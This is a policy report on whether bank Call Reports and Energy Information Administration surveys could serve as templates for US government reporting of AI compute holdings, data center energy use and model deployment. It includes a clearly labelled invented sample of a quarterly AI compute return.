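# Statistical reporting regimes in other industries as templates for AI disclosure

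## What a reporting regime is and what one would count for AI

A reporting regime legally requires a defined group to file the same data items with a government at fixed intervals. In the United States, banks, investment managers, broadcasters, energy companies and large industrial emitters all file such reports. AI has no settled equivalent. Governments have to rely mostly on what companies choose to publish and on outside estimates to learn who holds the computing power used to train and run AI models (compute), or where companies and public bodies use those models (deployment).

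Five US regimes offer templates:

- Every federally insured bank files a Call Report each quarter, a standard set of accounts that supervisors use to watch its condition.
- Investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities list their holdings each quarter on Form 13F of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
- Broadcasters tell the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), normally every two years, who owns each station.
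- The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, surveys energy companies by weekly, monthly and annual form and publishes national statistics from the answers.
- Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up in 2009 and in 2025 proposed largely to end, facilities above a set size, usually 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, report their emissions for publication.

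### The parts of a regime

EIA is proposing a survey that comes close to covering AI and illustrates most parts of a reporting regime. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency gave notice on November 27, 2026, of Form EIA-872, an annual survey of energy use at data centers, the buildings that house large computer systems.

The filer is the company, facility or person who must submit the report. EIA expects about 1,400 filers. The reporting threshold is the size above which a company or facility must file, here one megawatt of design capacity for computing equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 350 to 700 watts as the maximum rating of an advanced data center GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. A megawatt would power roughly 1,400 to 2,900 such chips, or fewer after accounting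 for the rest of each server. The threshold is low compared with the capacity of the big technology companies' "hyperscale" sites, which exceed 100 megawatts.

The data items are the survey's questions. EIA wants data on energy consumption and the physical and operating features that affect it, but its notice does not list the individual items. The reference date is the day or period that the figures describe, here the year before the survey. The publication lag is the time between the reference date and the release of the data, so 2026 figures collected in a 2027 survey will be at least some months old when they are released.

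A reporting regime also has a publication rule, which determines whether the agency releases figures for each named company or facility (filer-level data) or only aggregates. Aggregates are totals and averages from which nobody should be able to recover a single filer's figure. EIA has chosen to release only aggregates.

The proposal is incomplete on the remaining elements, the legal authority for the duty and the penalty for ignoring it. EIA did not state in the notice whether companies would have to answer. This matters because in a pilot study that EIA reported on in 2021, the agency approached 50 data centers and got 9 usable responses, according to the Congressional Research Service.

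EIA estimates that filers spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on filing, at a cost of $1.16 million, or under nine hours and about $830 each.

### What the data are for

A government can collect company data to supervise the companies, to produce statistics, or to inform the public, and the purpose determines much of the design. A supervisor needs each firm's figures soon enough to act on them, and doesn't have to share them. A statistician isn't interested in any single firm, but needs truthful answers from nearly all of them and can promise secrecy to get those answers. Informing the public requires publishing figures under each firm's name, in a form outsiders can read and check, which limits how sensitive the questions can be.

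There are now proposals of all three sorts for data centers. Form EIA-872 is a statistical survey. The Data Center Oversight Act, a House bill (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026), is meant for the public. It would have EIA collect and publish who owns each data center, how much energy and water it uses, and which supply costs could be passed on to other customers. Companies that failed to report or misled the agency could be fined up to $1 million a day.

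Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the supervisory version. Under the proposal, the body that polices the reliability of the electric grid would bring large data centers under its standards. Their owners would then have to hand over simulation data, protective equipment settings, and consumption profiles in real time and a day ahead. An annual total would be of little use for policing reliability, because a data center's demand can jump or collapse in under a second during a training run. In Virginia, 60 data centers once dropped off the grid together after a voltage fluctuation, which forced operators to urgently cut power plant output. The equipment settings would be of no use to people living beside a data center.

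Many regimes serve more than one purpose. Supervisors are the main users of Call Reports, but anyone can download a given bank's.

### Clearance and confidentiality

Three pieces of US law and practice constrain any new form, whatever the industry.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it asks ten or more respondents the same questions. The agency invites public comment and then applies to OMB, as EIA (2012) described in a notice about changes to its electricity forms. EIA (2026) began the same process in May for a new annual survey of manufacturers' energy use. Form EIA-872 is open for comment until January 26, 2027.

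The kind of clearance also affects whether an agency can require answers. In March, EIA (2026) announced pilot studies covering 196 companies that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) explained in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that it ran the pilots under a generic OMB approval, which requires answers to be voluntary. It planned to develop a mandatory survey afterwards through the full procedure. EIA had already tried a faster route in 2024, when it began a survey of cryptocurrency miners under emergency approval. It stopped that survey and agreed, in a filing with a federal court in Texas, to destroy the data it had collected.

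The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers data that an agency collects for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. Officials may use those data only for statistics, so a regulator cannot use a company's answers to fine it. An official who willfully discloses an identifiable answer commits a felony. EIA intends to collect Form EIA-872 on these terms. The House bill could not use the same pledge, because its purpose is to publish the data.

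Confidential business information is a narrower protection, which an agency applies item by item. A filer can argue that releasing a particular figure would harm its competitive position. If the agency agrees, it withholds the figure from the public but can still use it to supervise the filer.

### What one could count

No single number measures AI, and different companies hold the candidates.

| Quantity | Possible unit | Who holds the figure |
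|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | chips, by model | chip sellers (what they shipped), owners (what they have) |
| Power capacity | megawatts | data center operators |
| Compute used in training | operations | AI developers |
| Capacity rented out | chip-hours, by customer | cloud providers |
| Deployment | users, text processed, agents running | companies that offer or use the models |

Accelerators are chips specialised for AI calculations, such as GPUs. One could count them at the point of sale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Sales records show where chips first went, but locating them now would require later reports. A simple count would also treat old chips as equal to new ones that are far faster, so reports would have to include each chip's model or convert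 the count into operations per second.

Power capacity is simpler for operators to state, since they plan and build around it, but it is a rough measure of AI. Data centers also run email, banking and video, and an Electric Power Research Institute estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service put AI at only 10 to 20 percent of their energy use in 2024. The amount of compute per megawatt also varies. The International Energy Agency estimates that GPU performance per watt improved at least a hundredfold between 2008 and 2023, so two buildings with the same electrical rating can differ widely in computing capacity. Only the operators have the data needed for a better measure, such as installed compute, how heavily the chips run, and the split between training and everyday use. Maksimov notes that few operators publish comprehensive electricity data, because they regard the details as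 proprietary. Of thirteen major operators that researchers examined in 2024, only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Developers are best placed to know this number, though methods of counting it were not fully standard when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* appeared. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government of training runs above a compute threshold. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

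Rented capacity matters because most AI development runs on chips the developer doesn't own. Cloud providers often bill by the chip-hour, so they already keep the records. But renting makes it harder to decide who "holds" the chips. One company may own the building, another the servers inside it, and a third may have leased the servers for two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly warns, about maps of AI hardware, that the country where a machine is located doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it. A regime therefore needs an attribution rule to decide who counts as holding or controlling an asset. Without one, all three companies might report the same chips, or none might.

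### Why compute is easier to count than deployment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four properties that make compute governable, and three of them bear directly on counting it. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips, a big building and large amounts of electricity. They are quantifiable because chips come in discrete units with published specifications. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a government could learn a lot from a handful of filers. In the early 2020s, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPU design, and TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, made the large majority of the most advanced chips.

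Deployed copies of a model are hard to count. A trained model can run on a relatively small amount of hardware, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers that make it up, can start another copy. If a developer has released the weights for download, no company can report how many copies are running. Compute records would still show who has the largest capacity to run models, but not the many small users.

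Even the big providers, which have records, lack a good unit for measuring use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes problems with the usual ones. Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, overstate use when a model "reasons" at length, because it can produce orders of magnitude more of them for a marginal gain. Providers also don't all count tokens the same way. Monthly user counts show how widely a consumer product has spread but miss almost all business use. Business spending on access to models leaves out the models that companies run in-house.

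It is also hard to add up use across several AI systems. A worker may use three in a day, and *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes a way for organisations to measure adoption from their own systems, does not settle how to combine them. Its method also excludes small teams by design. Counting from outside gives a range at best. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), researchers searched 128,018 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs with some independence. They found adoption of between 22 and 29 percent in February 2026, and thought this was more likely to be an undercount than an overcount.

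Some of this comes from inconsistent definitions, which a standard form could fix. In *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, the estimates for an ordinary chat answer agree within a factor of 1.8 once they cover the same equipment and the same task. The database's estimates span six orders of magnitude, from one simple model calculation to a day's work by coding agents, so a form that collected only a count of "uses" would produce a meaningless total. Better definitions would greatly improve the figures from large providers, but they wouldn't help count copies that no provider can see.

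### Shares and the concentration of power

Whoever holds a chip can generally decide who else may use it, so if a few companies hold most of the compute, they can decide who gets to build and run advanced AI, and on what terms. To find out whether a few companies do hold most of it, a government needs each firm's share, which is the firm's capacity divided by the total. A company that reports 3 gigawatts of AI capacity has a 12 percent share if the national total is 25 gigawatts, but a 7.5 percent share if the total is 40. Errors in the total have a larger effect on the usual antitrust index of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's share. A total that is 10 percent too low makes the index about 23 percent too high.

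The data for both halves of the fraction are currently weak. The US government's main source for total data center electricity use, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), is a modeled estimate based on equipment shipments, estimates of each device's annual consumption and simulations of cooling systems. Figures for single firms come from the firms themselves, and each reports differently. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of how AI affects different countries, had to use Anthropic's figures for use of its Claude models in 114 countries, OpenAI's rankings of ChatGPT use per head in 88, and Microsoft's estimates of overall adoption in 106. These measures are too different to add together or divide by one another.

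Form EIA-872 would improve the total, at least for electricity, while keeping the firms' figures confidential. A list of holdings by named company would reveal firms' figures without improving the total, and unless it covered nearly everyone, calculated shares would change whenever its coverage did. In the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for example, China's share of computing performance rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to around 15 percent by March 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

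## The case for a quarterly company return, on the model of bank Call Reports

Anyone can work out what share of US bank deposits each bank holds, because every insured bank reports its deposits for the same day and under the same definitions. When banks in different states want to merge, the law requires regulators to determine whether the merged bank would control more than 10 percent of all deposits at insured institutions. They use Call Reports to do this, according to *Request for Information* (2025), a joint notice from the three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC).

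Nobody can yet make the same calculation for AI compute. The main argument for a quarterly AI return is that it would supply both the company figures and the national total, using one set of definitions. If every large AI developer and cloud provider had to tell a supervisor how much compute it owned, rented and used, the supervisor could calculate any company's share and track how it changed.

A supervisor who kept some of the answers private could also ask for information that companies would rather not publish, such as how they divide their compute between training new models and running existing ones, and how much they reserve for their own staff. That last figure might be the earliest sign that a company was getting far more out of its models than its customers were. The return would cost little, since few companies would file it and most of them already keep the records.

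### How a Call Report works

Section 1817(a) of title 12 of the U.S. Code requires each insured bank to make four "reports of condition" a year to its federal regulator. The regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, the Federal Reserve for state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for other state banks. The heads of the three agencies choose the dates, which are the same for every bank. Congress specified a few items, mostly about deposits, and left the rest to the agencies, so they can add a question without a new law, although they still need Paperwork Reduction Act clearance.

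Regulators issue three versions of the form through a council called the FFIEC. The hours below are from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025).

| Form | Main filers | Estimated hours per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| FFIEC 031 | banks with foreign offices, or with at least $100 billion in assets | 86.25 |
| FFIEC 041 | other banks with domestic offices only | 55.56 |
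| FFIEC 051 | domestic banks with less than $5 billion in assets | 34.99 |

The agencies expect 4,476 filers, who between them spend about 726,000 hours a year on the reports.

The longest form runs to 88 pages in the FFIEC's *Draft Reporting Form for Call Report Revisions* (2024). Each of its schedules covers one subject, such as securities, loans, late payments, deposits or capital. Some requirements within the form also depend on a bank's size. For example, only banks with $10 billion or more in assets have to break down their asset-backed securities by type. Banks complete some lines only in June and December. The regulators also change the categories as banking changes. The 2024 revisions split loans to financial companies that aren't banks into five kinds, including loans to private equity funds.

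Banks report their position at the end of each quarter and have 30 days to file, or 35 if they have more than one foreign office. The figures for June 30, 2026, were due on July 30, according to the FDIC, OCC and Federal Reserve's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026). The FDIC (2026) published industry totals from 4,238 banks on August 25, 56 days after the quarter ended.

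Banks file electronically, and the receiving system runs automatic checks. Many of these are arithmetic, such as whether total loans on the loan schedule equal the loan lines on the balance sheet, and whether the six kinds of asset-backed security add up to their reported total. A bank has to correct any figure that fails an arithmetic check. It also has to explain figures that are possible but odd, such as a sudden jump since last quarter.

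The bank's chief financial officer signs the report. Two or three directors, depending on the type of bank, also attest that they have examined it and believe it is correct. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, was one of the directors who attested to the bank's report for the end of 2021 (JPMorgan, 2022).

Daily fines back this up. For state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, the U.S. Code sets a maximum of $2,000 a day for an inadvertent error, and the bank has to prove that it was inadvertent and that it had reasonable procedures for avoiding one. The limit is $20,000 a day for other missing, late or false reports. For a report that is false knowingly or through recklessness, it is $1 million a day or 1 percent of the bank's assets, whichever is less. The U.S. Code has the same top fine for national banks. (These are the amounts in the statute, before adjustment for inflation.)

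The agencies then release the reports bank by bank, withholding only selected items.

### What the data have done

Examiners normally visit a bank every 12 months, or every 18 if it meets certain criteria. Between visits, the agencies monitor each bank through its quarterly filings, and they can bring an examination forward if the numbers get worse. They now rely on the filings more, because in September 2026 they made more community banks eligible for the 18-month cycle, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

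Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther tested how well such monitoring works in *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998) by comparing two ways of predicting whether a US bank would survive. One was the rating examiners had given the bank on their last visit, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. The other was a statistical model that used the bank's quarterly accounts. Once a rating was more than about two quarters old, the model was usually more accurate, partly because it had new data on every bank every quarter.

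This is good evidence that frequent standard filings are worth having, but weaker evidence that they could work alone. The accounts in the model came from banks that examiners visited regularly, and expecting those visits gave the banks a reason to report honestly.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is harder to interpret. The Call Report lists the cost and current value of a bank's bonds, as well as its deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners have the most reason to run. Silicon Valley Bank's report for the end of 2022 showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, a loss nearly as large as its equity, and that about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

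So the warning was on file for weeks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review, published that April, that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they did find. Better data would not have fixed these failures, and no quarterly report could have tracked the run itself, which took about two days.

Some other banks also reported unreliable figures for uninsured deposits. In July 2023 the FDIC wrote to banks that some of them had been leaving out uninsured deposits that they had backed with collateral, or deposits belonging to their own subsidiaries, though the instructions allowed neither omission. The FDIC was then planning to recover the cost of that spring's failures through a charge based on uninsured deposits, so a bank that reported a lower figure would pay less. Whether or not any bank had this in mind, the errors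 got past the directors' signatures and the automatic checks, which can pass a total that is arithmetically correct but incomplete.

### The streamlining review

The statute requires the agencies to review the Call Report every five years and to drop items they no longer need. On December 1, 2025, ahead of the next review, they asked the public 21 questions about how to shorten it, including which lines took the most work, whether larger banks should be able to use the short form, and which data could be collected less often. They also pointed out that with less data they might need more examinations.

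The American Bankers Association (ABA) submitted more than 70 recommendations, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. Its letter complained that the form had come to include items for "secondary purposes, such as industry research or policy analysis", and asked the agencies to remove everything without a direct link to supervision. ICBA, which represents community banks, has pressed for a short form with only financial statements and key capital figures. *Response to December 1, 2025, Request For Information* (Finley, 2026), written for the consultancy FinPro, proposed changes that would put fewer examiners on site for less time.

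As of July 2, 2026, the agencies had not removed anything from the form. They were still reading the comments, and planned to propose revisions based on those comments and on the full review due in 2027. Meanwhile, they had added two lines to the longest form, on a capital rule for the very largest banks. They had first proposed those lines in July 2025, so even a minor and uncontroversial change took almost a year.

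The slowness of the two-line change is a bad sign for AI, where the important quantities may change within a year. The ABA's complaint would apply more strongly to an AI return, because much of the interest in AI data comes from people who want it for research and policy. A supervisor should expect to lose any line it had no use for. Copying the five-year review would at least give companies a regular occasion to object.

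### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

No well-known proposal is called an "AI call report", but the US government came closest to one in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule was meant to implement the reporting provisions of President Biden's Executive Order 14110. On January 26, 2024, BIS had sent a mandatory one-time survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. The rule would have required them to report quarterly.

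A company would have had to report if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in which the connections between machines ran at more than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A cluster would need 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, to reach the second threshold. At its theoretical maximum, that cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or a little under 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so they would take longer.

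Under the procedure, the company would email BIS a notification of its activities, including those planned for the next six months, by the 15th of April, July, October and January. BIS would then send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and 7 days to provide any clarification BIS requested. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

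BIS would have had to ask about:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber security around it;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them;
- anything else relevant to the safety and reliability of the models or to national security.

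BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that the new filers would together spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. With 15 filers, that is about 333 hours each, close to the 345 hours a year a bank spends on the longest Call Report. The answers would have been confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law BIS relied on, unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defense.

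The BIS rule would have resembled a Call Report in its quarterly timing and small number of filers, but it had no standard form. BIS would have sent each company questions after hearing from it, and the rule didn't guarantee that any two companies would get the same questions or give answers that could be added together. The rule's list of required topics covered only models, although the order also applied to large clusters. BIS could have asked about clusters anyway, because the list was open-ended. The list also omitted customers and how widely the models were used.

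The second threshold also applied to each cluster separately. A company with five separate clusters of 9 × 10^19 operations per second would have had more than four times the threshold in total but would not have had to report any of them. This may not have mattered much for finding out who was about to train a very large model, but it would have mattered a great deal for working out who held what share of the country's compute.

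The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as a way to understand the abilities and security of the most advanced systems, in the tradition of the bureau's surveys of defense suppliers. BIS was not trying to measure shares.

BIS took comments, some of them critical, until October 11, 2024, and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The quarterly duty never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but not necessarily the power, which BIS traced to the Defense Production Act and a separate order from 2012. Banks' duty to file has been much more durable because Congress wrote it into a statute that applies directly to them.

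### What an AI return could look like

The company and all the figures in the sample return below are invented. Each unit is 10^18 operations per second of theoretical maximum capacity, counted using the method BIS proposed. The figures are quarterly averages, which are harder for companies to improve with last-minute changes than a count on the last day of the quarter.

| Line | Item | Units |
|---|---|---|
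| **A** | **Chips owned** | |
| A1 | 200,000 older chips, at 10^15 operations per second each | 200 |
| A2 | 100,000 newer chips, at 2.5 × 10^15 each | 250 |
| A3 | Total owned | 450 |
| **B** | **Capacity rented** | |
| B1 | Rented in, with the name of each supplier | 150 |
| B2 | Rented out, with the name of each large customer | 100 |
| B3 | Available to the company | 500 |
| **C** | **Use of available capacity** | |
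| C1 | Training and research | 300 |
| C2 | Serving (running finished models) | 150 |
| C3 | Idle or under repair | 50 |
| **D** | **Serving, by type of customer** | |
| D1 | Consumers | 60 |
| D2 | Businesses | 70 |
| D3 | Governments | 10 |
| D4 | The company's own staff and systems | 10 |

The schedules must be consistent with one another, as on the Call Report. Line B3 must equal A3 plus B1 minus B2, the three lines of Schedule C must add up to B3, and the four lines of Schedule D must add up to C2. If the company raised its serving figure to 200 and changed nothing else, the filing software would reject the return.

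Schedule B allows another check between companies. If this company rents its 150 units from one cloud provider, that provider should report 150 units against this company's name in its own line B2. The schedule also prevents double counting. If everyone in the chain files, the sum of line B3 across all companies includes each chip once, under whoever has the use of it. Suppose that sum is 10,000 units and companies own all of them. This company then has the use of 5 percent of the total but owns only 4.5 percent. A supervisor interested in concentration would want both numbers, which would be far apart for a company that rented nearly everything.

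Schedule D measures deployment in compute. This avoids the trouble with counting users or tokens, and it lets a supervisor compare an office assistant with a coding agent on one scale. But it doesn't show what customers do with the models, and it still misses downloaded models. If a developer sells through another company's cloud, it might not know what kind of customer it is serving, and the cloud provider would then have to fill in the schedule.

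Smaller companies could file a short form with only Schedules A and B, much as small banks file the FFIEC 051.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

The government has leverage over a bank through its charter, which is a licence to operate, and its deposit insurance. Insurance also gives the government a direct use for the data, because the FDIC pays when a bank fails and calculates each bank's premium partly from its Call Report. An AI company in the United States needs no comparable licence and gets no comparable guarantee. The government would have to create or designate a supervisor, which would need another reason to collect the data every quarter.

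The record on predicting failures probably won't carry over to AI either. Cole and Gunther could build a model because there were thousands of banks and many had failed on dates that were easy to establish. An AI return would have about 15 filers and no agreed equivalent of a failure, so there would be nothing to fit a model to. It is much better suited to the merger calculation, which needs only a complete set of filers and one definition.

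Those definitions would take work. Banks fill in the Call Report from ledgers that already follow common accounting rules, yet some have told the agencies that they still prepare parts of it by hand. AI companies have no common rules for where training ends and serving begins. The same chips may run a model that answers customers' questions during the day and generates training data for its successor at night. Two honest companies could report this work on different lines, so Schedule C would be unreliable until a regulator had settled many such cases.

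Examination is the biggest gap. When a bank's figures look wrong, an examiner can inspect the loans. Without examiners, an AI supervisor would have to rely on outside records, such as those of chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers. These would be a fairly good check on the first half of the return, but they would not show whether a company had reported training as serving, or how much of its serving was for its own use. Checking that would require access to the company's internal logs.

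## The case for a confidential government survey, on the model of the Energy Information Administration

A statistical survey would be easier to set up for AI than a quarterly return like the Call Report, because it doesn't need a supervisor. The agency that runs it collects companies' answers and adds them up, without licensing the companies or deciding which of them are in trouble.

Companies also have less reason to distort their figures. When the FDIC planned a charge based on uninsured deposits, a bank could save money by reporting fewer of them. A company gains nothing by giving a low figure in a confidential survey, because no regulator or competitor will see it. If the law also requires every company above a certain size to answer, the agency should get truthful figures from nearly the whole industry, and the public gets a total it can rely on. But nobody outside the agency learns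 what any one company holds.

### Why Congress created EIA

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and drivers queued for fuel. Federal officials had few figures of their own on how much oil was in storage or on its way, and relied heavily on data from the oil companies and their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. Many Americans suspected the companies of holding oil back to raise prices, and the government had no good way to check whether they were.

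The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 gave officials the power to demand energy data. EIA, which Congress created in 1977 as part of the new Department of Energy, now holds that power. The power covers anyone who runs a facility engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" (statute quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A large data center is plainly a major consumer, so EIA can require one to report its energy use without a new law.

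Congress also exempted EIA's data, analysis and forecasts from approval by any other federal official, as the agency states in its press releases. This independence would matter for AI because the federal government promotes the industry and buys from it, so it has an interest in how the numbers look.

### Surveys at different speeds

EIA runs dozens of surveys. They differ in how fast they are and in how much they reveal about each filer.

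| Survey | Who files | How often | What EIA releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly petroleum forms | refiners, pipelines, storage terminals, importers | weekly | national and regional totals |
| Form EIA-912 | operators of underground gas storage | weekly | regional totals, under CIPSEA |
| Form EIA-923 | power plants | monthly or annually | fuel used and power produced at each plant |
| Form EIA-860 | power plants of 1 megawatt or more | annually | each plant's location, capacity and owners |
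| Form EIA-861 | utilities and other sellers of electricity | annually | each company's sales, revenue and customer numbers |
| Form EIA-930 | regional grid operators | hourly | each operator's demand and supply |
| Commercial buildings survey | a sample of buildings | every several years | national and regional totals, under CIPSEA |

The four electricity forms in the table belong to a set of ten that EIA renews together. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* calls this set the primary source of information on the country's power system.

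The weekly petroleum figures describe the week to Friday and normally come out the following Wednesday. EIA can work this fast because it doesn't ask everyone. It surveys all companies monthly, and only the larger ones weekly. To estimate a weekly total, it assumes that the small companies have moved in line with the large ones:

weekly total = last monthly total × (large companies' figure this week ÷ the same companies' figure in the last monthly survey)

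Suppose all companies held 100 million barrels in the last monthly survey, and the large ones held 90 million. If the large ones report 81 million this week, the estimate for all companies is 100 × 81/90, or 90 million barrels. The same method would suit AI compute, since a few companies hold so much of it. An agency could survey every data center once a year and the ten largest operators every quarter, and publish a quarterly estimate of the total. The estimate would be too low if the smaller operators grew much faster than the large ones, but the next annual survey would correct it.

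EIA also keeps some data more confidential than others. It publishes the capacity, location and owners of power plants down to 1 megawatt, including each owner's percentage share of jointly owned generators. It withholds individual companies' answers to the weekly petroleum forms, but it protects them as business information rather than under CIPSEA, so it can share them with other federal agencies for official use. Under CIPSEA, it cannot share a company's answers for enforcement. An AI survey could follow the petroleum rule, publishing only totals but letting officials see each company's answers. Companies would then have to trust every agency that might request their answers.

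### From the senators' letter to Form EIA-872

EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, said in December 2025 that the agency should collect data on data centers. On March 25, 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Abbey asking for a mandatory annual survey. Three weeks earlier, seven technology companies had signed a pledge with the Trump administration to pay for the power supplies and grid equipment their data centers need. The senators wanted data that would show whether the companies kept the pledge.

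Their list of questions was long. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, it included:

- hourly, annual and peak electricity use;
- the rates data centers pay, and their upfront payments and deposits to utilities;
- how far they can reduce demand when the grid is short of power;
- what grid upgrades they make necessary, and how utilities divide the cost among customers;
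- how much energy AI servers use compared with general cloud computing.

The senators also recommended that EIA make the information public.

On the same day, EIA announced its voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies, with web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews around Washington, DC. EIA asked each company about at least one data center in the region, so a company with dozens of sites could have complied by describing only its most efficient one. That is acceptable for testing whether people understand the questions, but it would be a poor way to estimate a total.

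EIA (2026) wrote in its reply of April 9 that the pilots covered topics including annual electricity use, power generated on site, the type of data center, its age and floor area, its cooling, and "server metrics", which the letter didn't define. EIA gave companies in different places different subsets of the questions to limit the work. It planned to finish a second round of pilots, in at least three more states, by September 30, and then to run a mandatory survey.

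The senators announced this as a victory, but the title of the announcement from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), slightly overstated EIA's position. In its letter, the agency said only that it "currently" planned to develop such a survey.

On November 27, EIA published its proposal for Form EIA-872, the annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more. The proposal is part of the agency's wider move from surveying energy use every several years to surveying it annually. EIA defines a data center as a building, or a clearly separate part of one, that mainly houses computing equipment, together with its power and cooling systems. A campus of several buildings that share power and cooling also has to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

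The notice leaves open whether filing would be mandatory, but EIA probably intends to require answers, since it has the legal power to do so and ran the pilots to prepare for a mandatory survey. It will have to decide before it sends out the form, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to tell respondents whether they must answer.

At the response rate of EIA's earlier pilot, 9 out of 50, the survey would get about 250 replies from 1,400 filers. Which filers replied would also matter. Suppose that 1,390 data centers use 10 megawatts each on average and the ten largest use 500 megawatts each. The ten largest are less than 1 percent of the filers, but if they declined and everyone else replied, the survey would miss about a quarter of the power. EIA could estimate their use, but it would then lack reported figures for the part of the industry that matters most for AI.

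### What filing would cost

EIA estimates that Form EIA-872 would take each filer 8.7 hours and cost $827. A bank that files the longest version of the Call Report spends about forty times as long on it each year, and all the survey's filers together would spend less than 2 percent of the time that banks spend on Call Reports.

The cost would be higher for companies with many sites. A company with 50 data centers, filing separately for each at the average rate, would spend about 436 hours and $41,000 a year, which is still tiny compared with the cost of even a small data center. The estimate may also be too low, since EIA has not yet published the questions. An operator can find its annual electricity use on its utility bill, but it might have no record of the split between AI servers and other servers, especially if it rents out space and its tenants own the machines.

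Companies are more likely to object to the risk of a leak than to the time the survey takes. A file listing the power use, location and servers of every large US data center would be worth stealing, and CIPSEA's criminal penalty for officials who disclose answers would not help a company whose figures were stolen.

### The Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress has meanwhile ordered EIA to collect data on computing from electric utilities. The House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, 2026, according to Indianz.Com's *Roll Call* (2026), and the president signed it two days later, as The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records. The act requires EIA to change Form EIA-861 to cover sites with computing loads, 商傳媒 reported.

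On Form EIA-861, companies that sell electricity currently divide their sales among residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers. Most data centers count as commercial, along with shops, schools and offices, so nobody can separate their share from the total. If the new form gives computing its own line, EIA will have a figure for sales to data centers that doesn't depend on the cooperation of their owners.

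It would also provide a check on Form EIA-872. If data centers reported using 250 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in a year, of which they generated 20 themselves, then utilities should report selling them about 230. A much higher figure from the utilities would suggest that some data centers had not filed or had underreported their use. But utilities can't replace the survey, because they have no data on the power a data center generates on its own site or on the servers inside.

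Form EIA-861 data could reveal electricity use that EIA would be promising to keep confidential on Form EIA-872. EIA publishes Form EIA-861 company by company, so if a small utility has only one data center among its customers, the utility's computing line would be that data center's electricity use. EIA will have to decide whether to withhold such lines.

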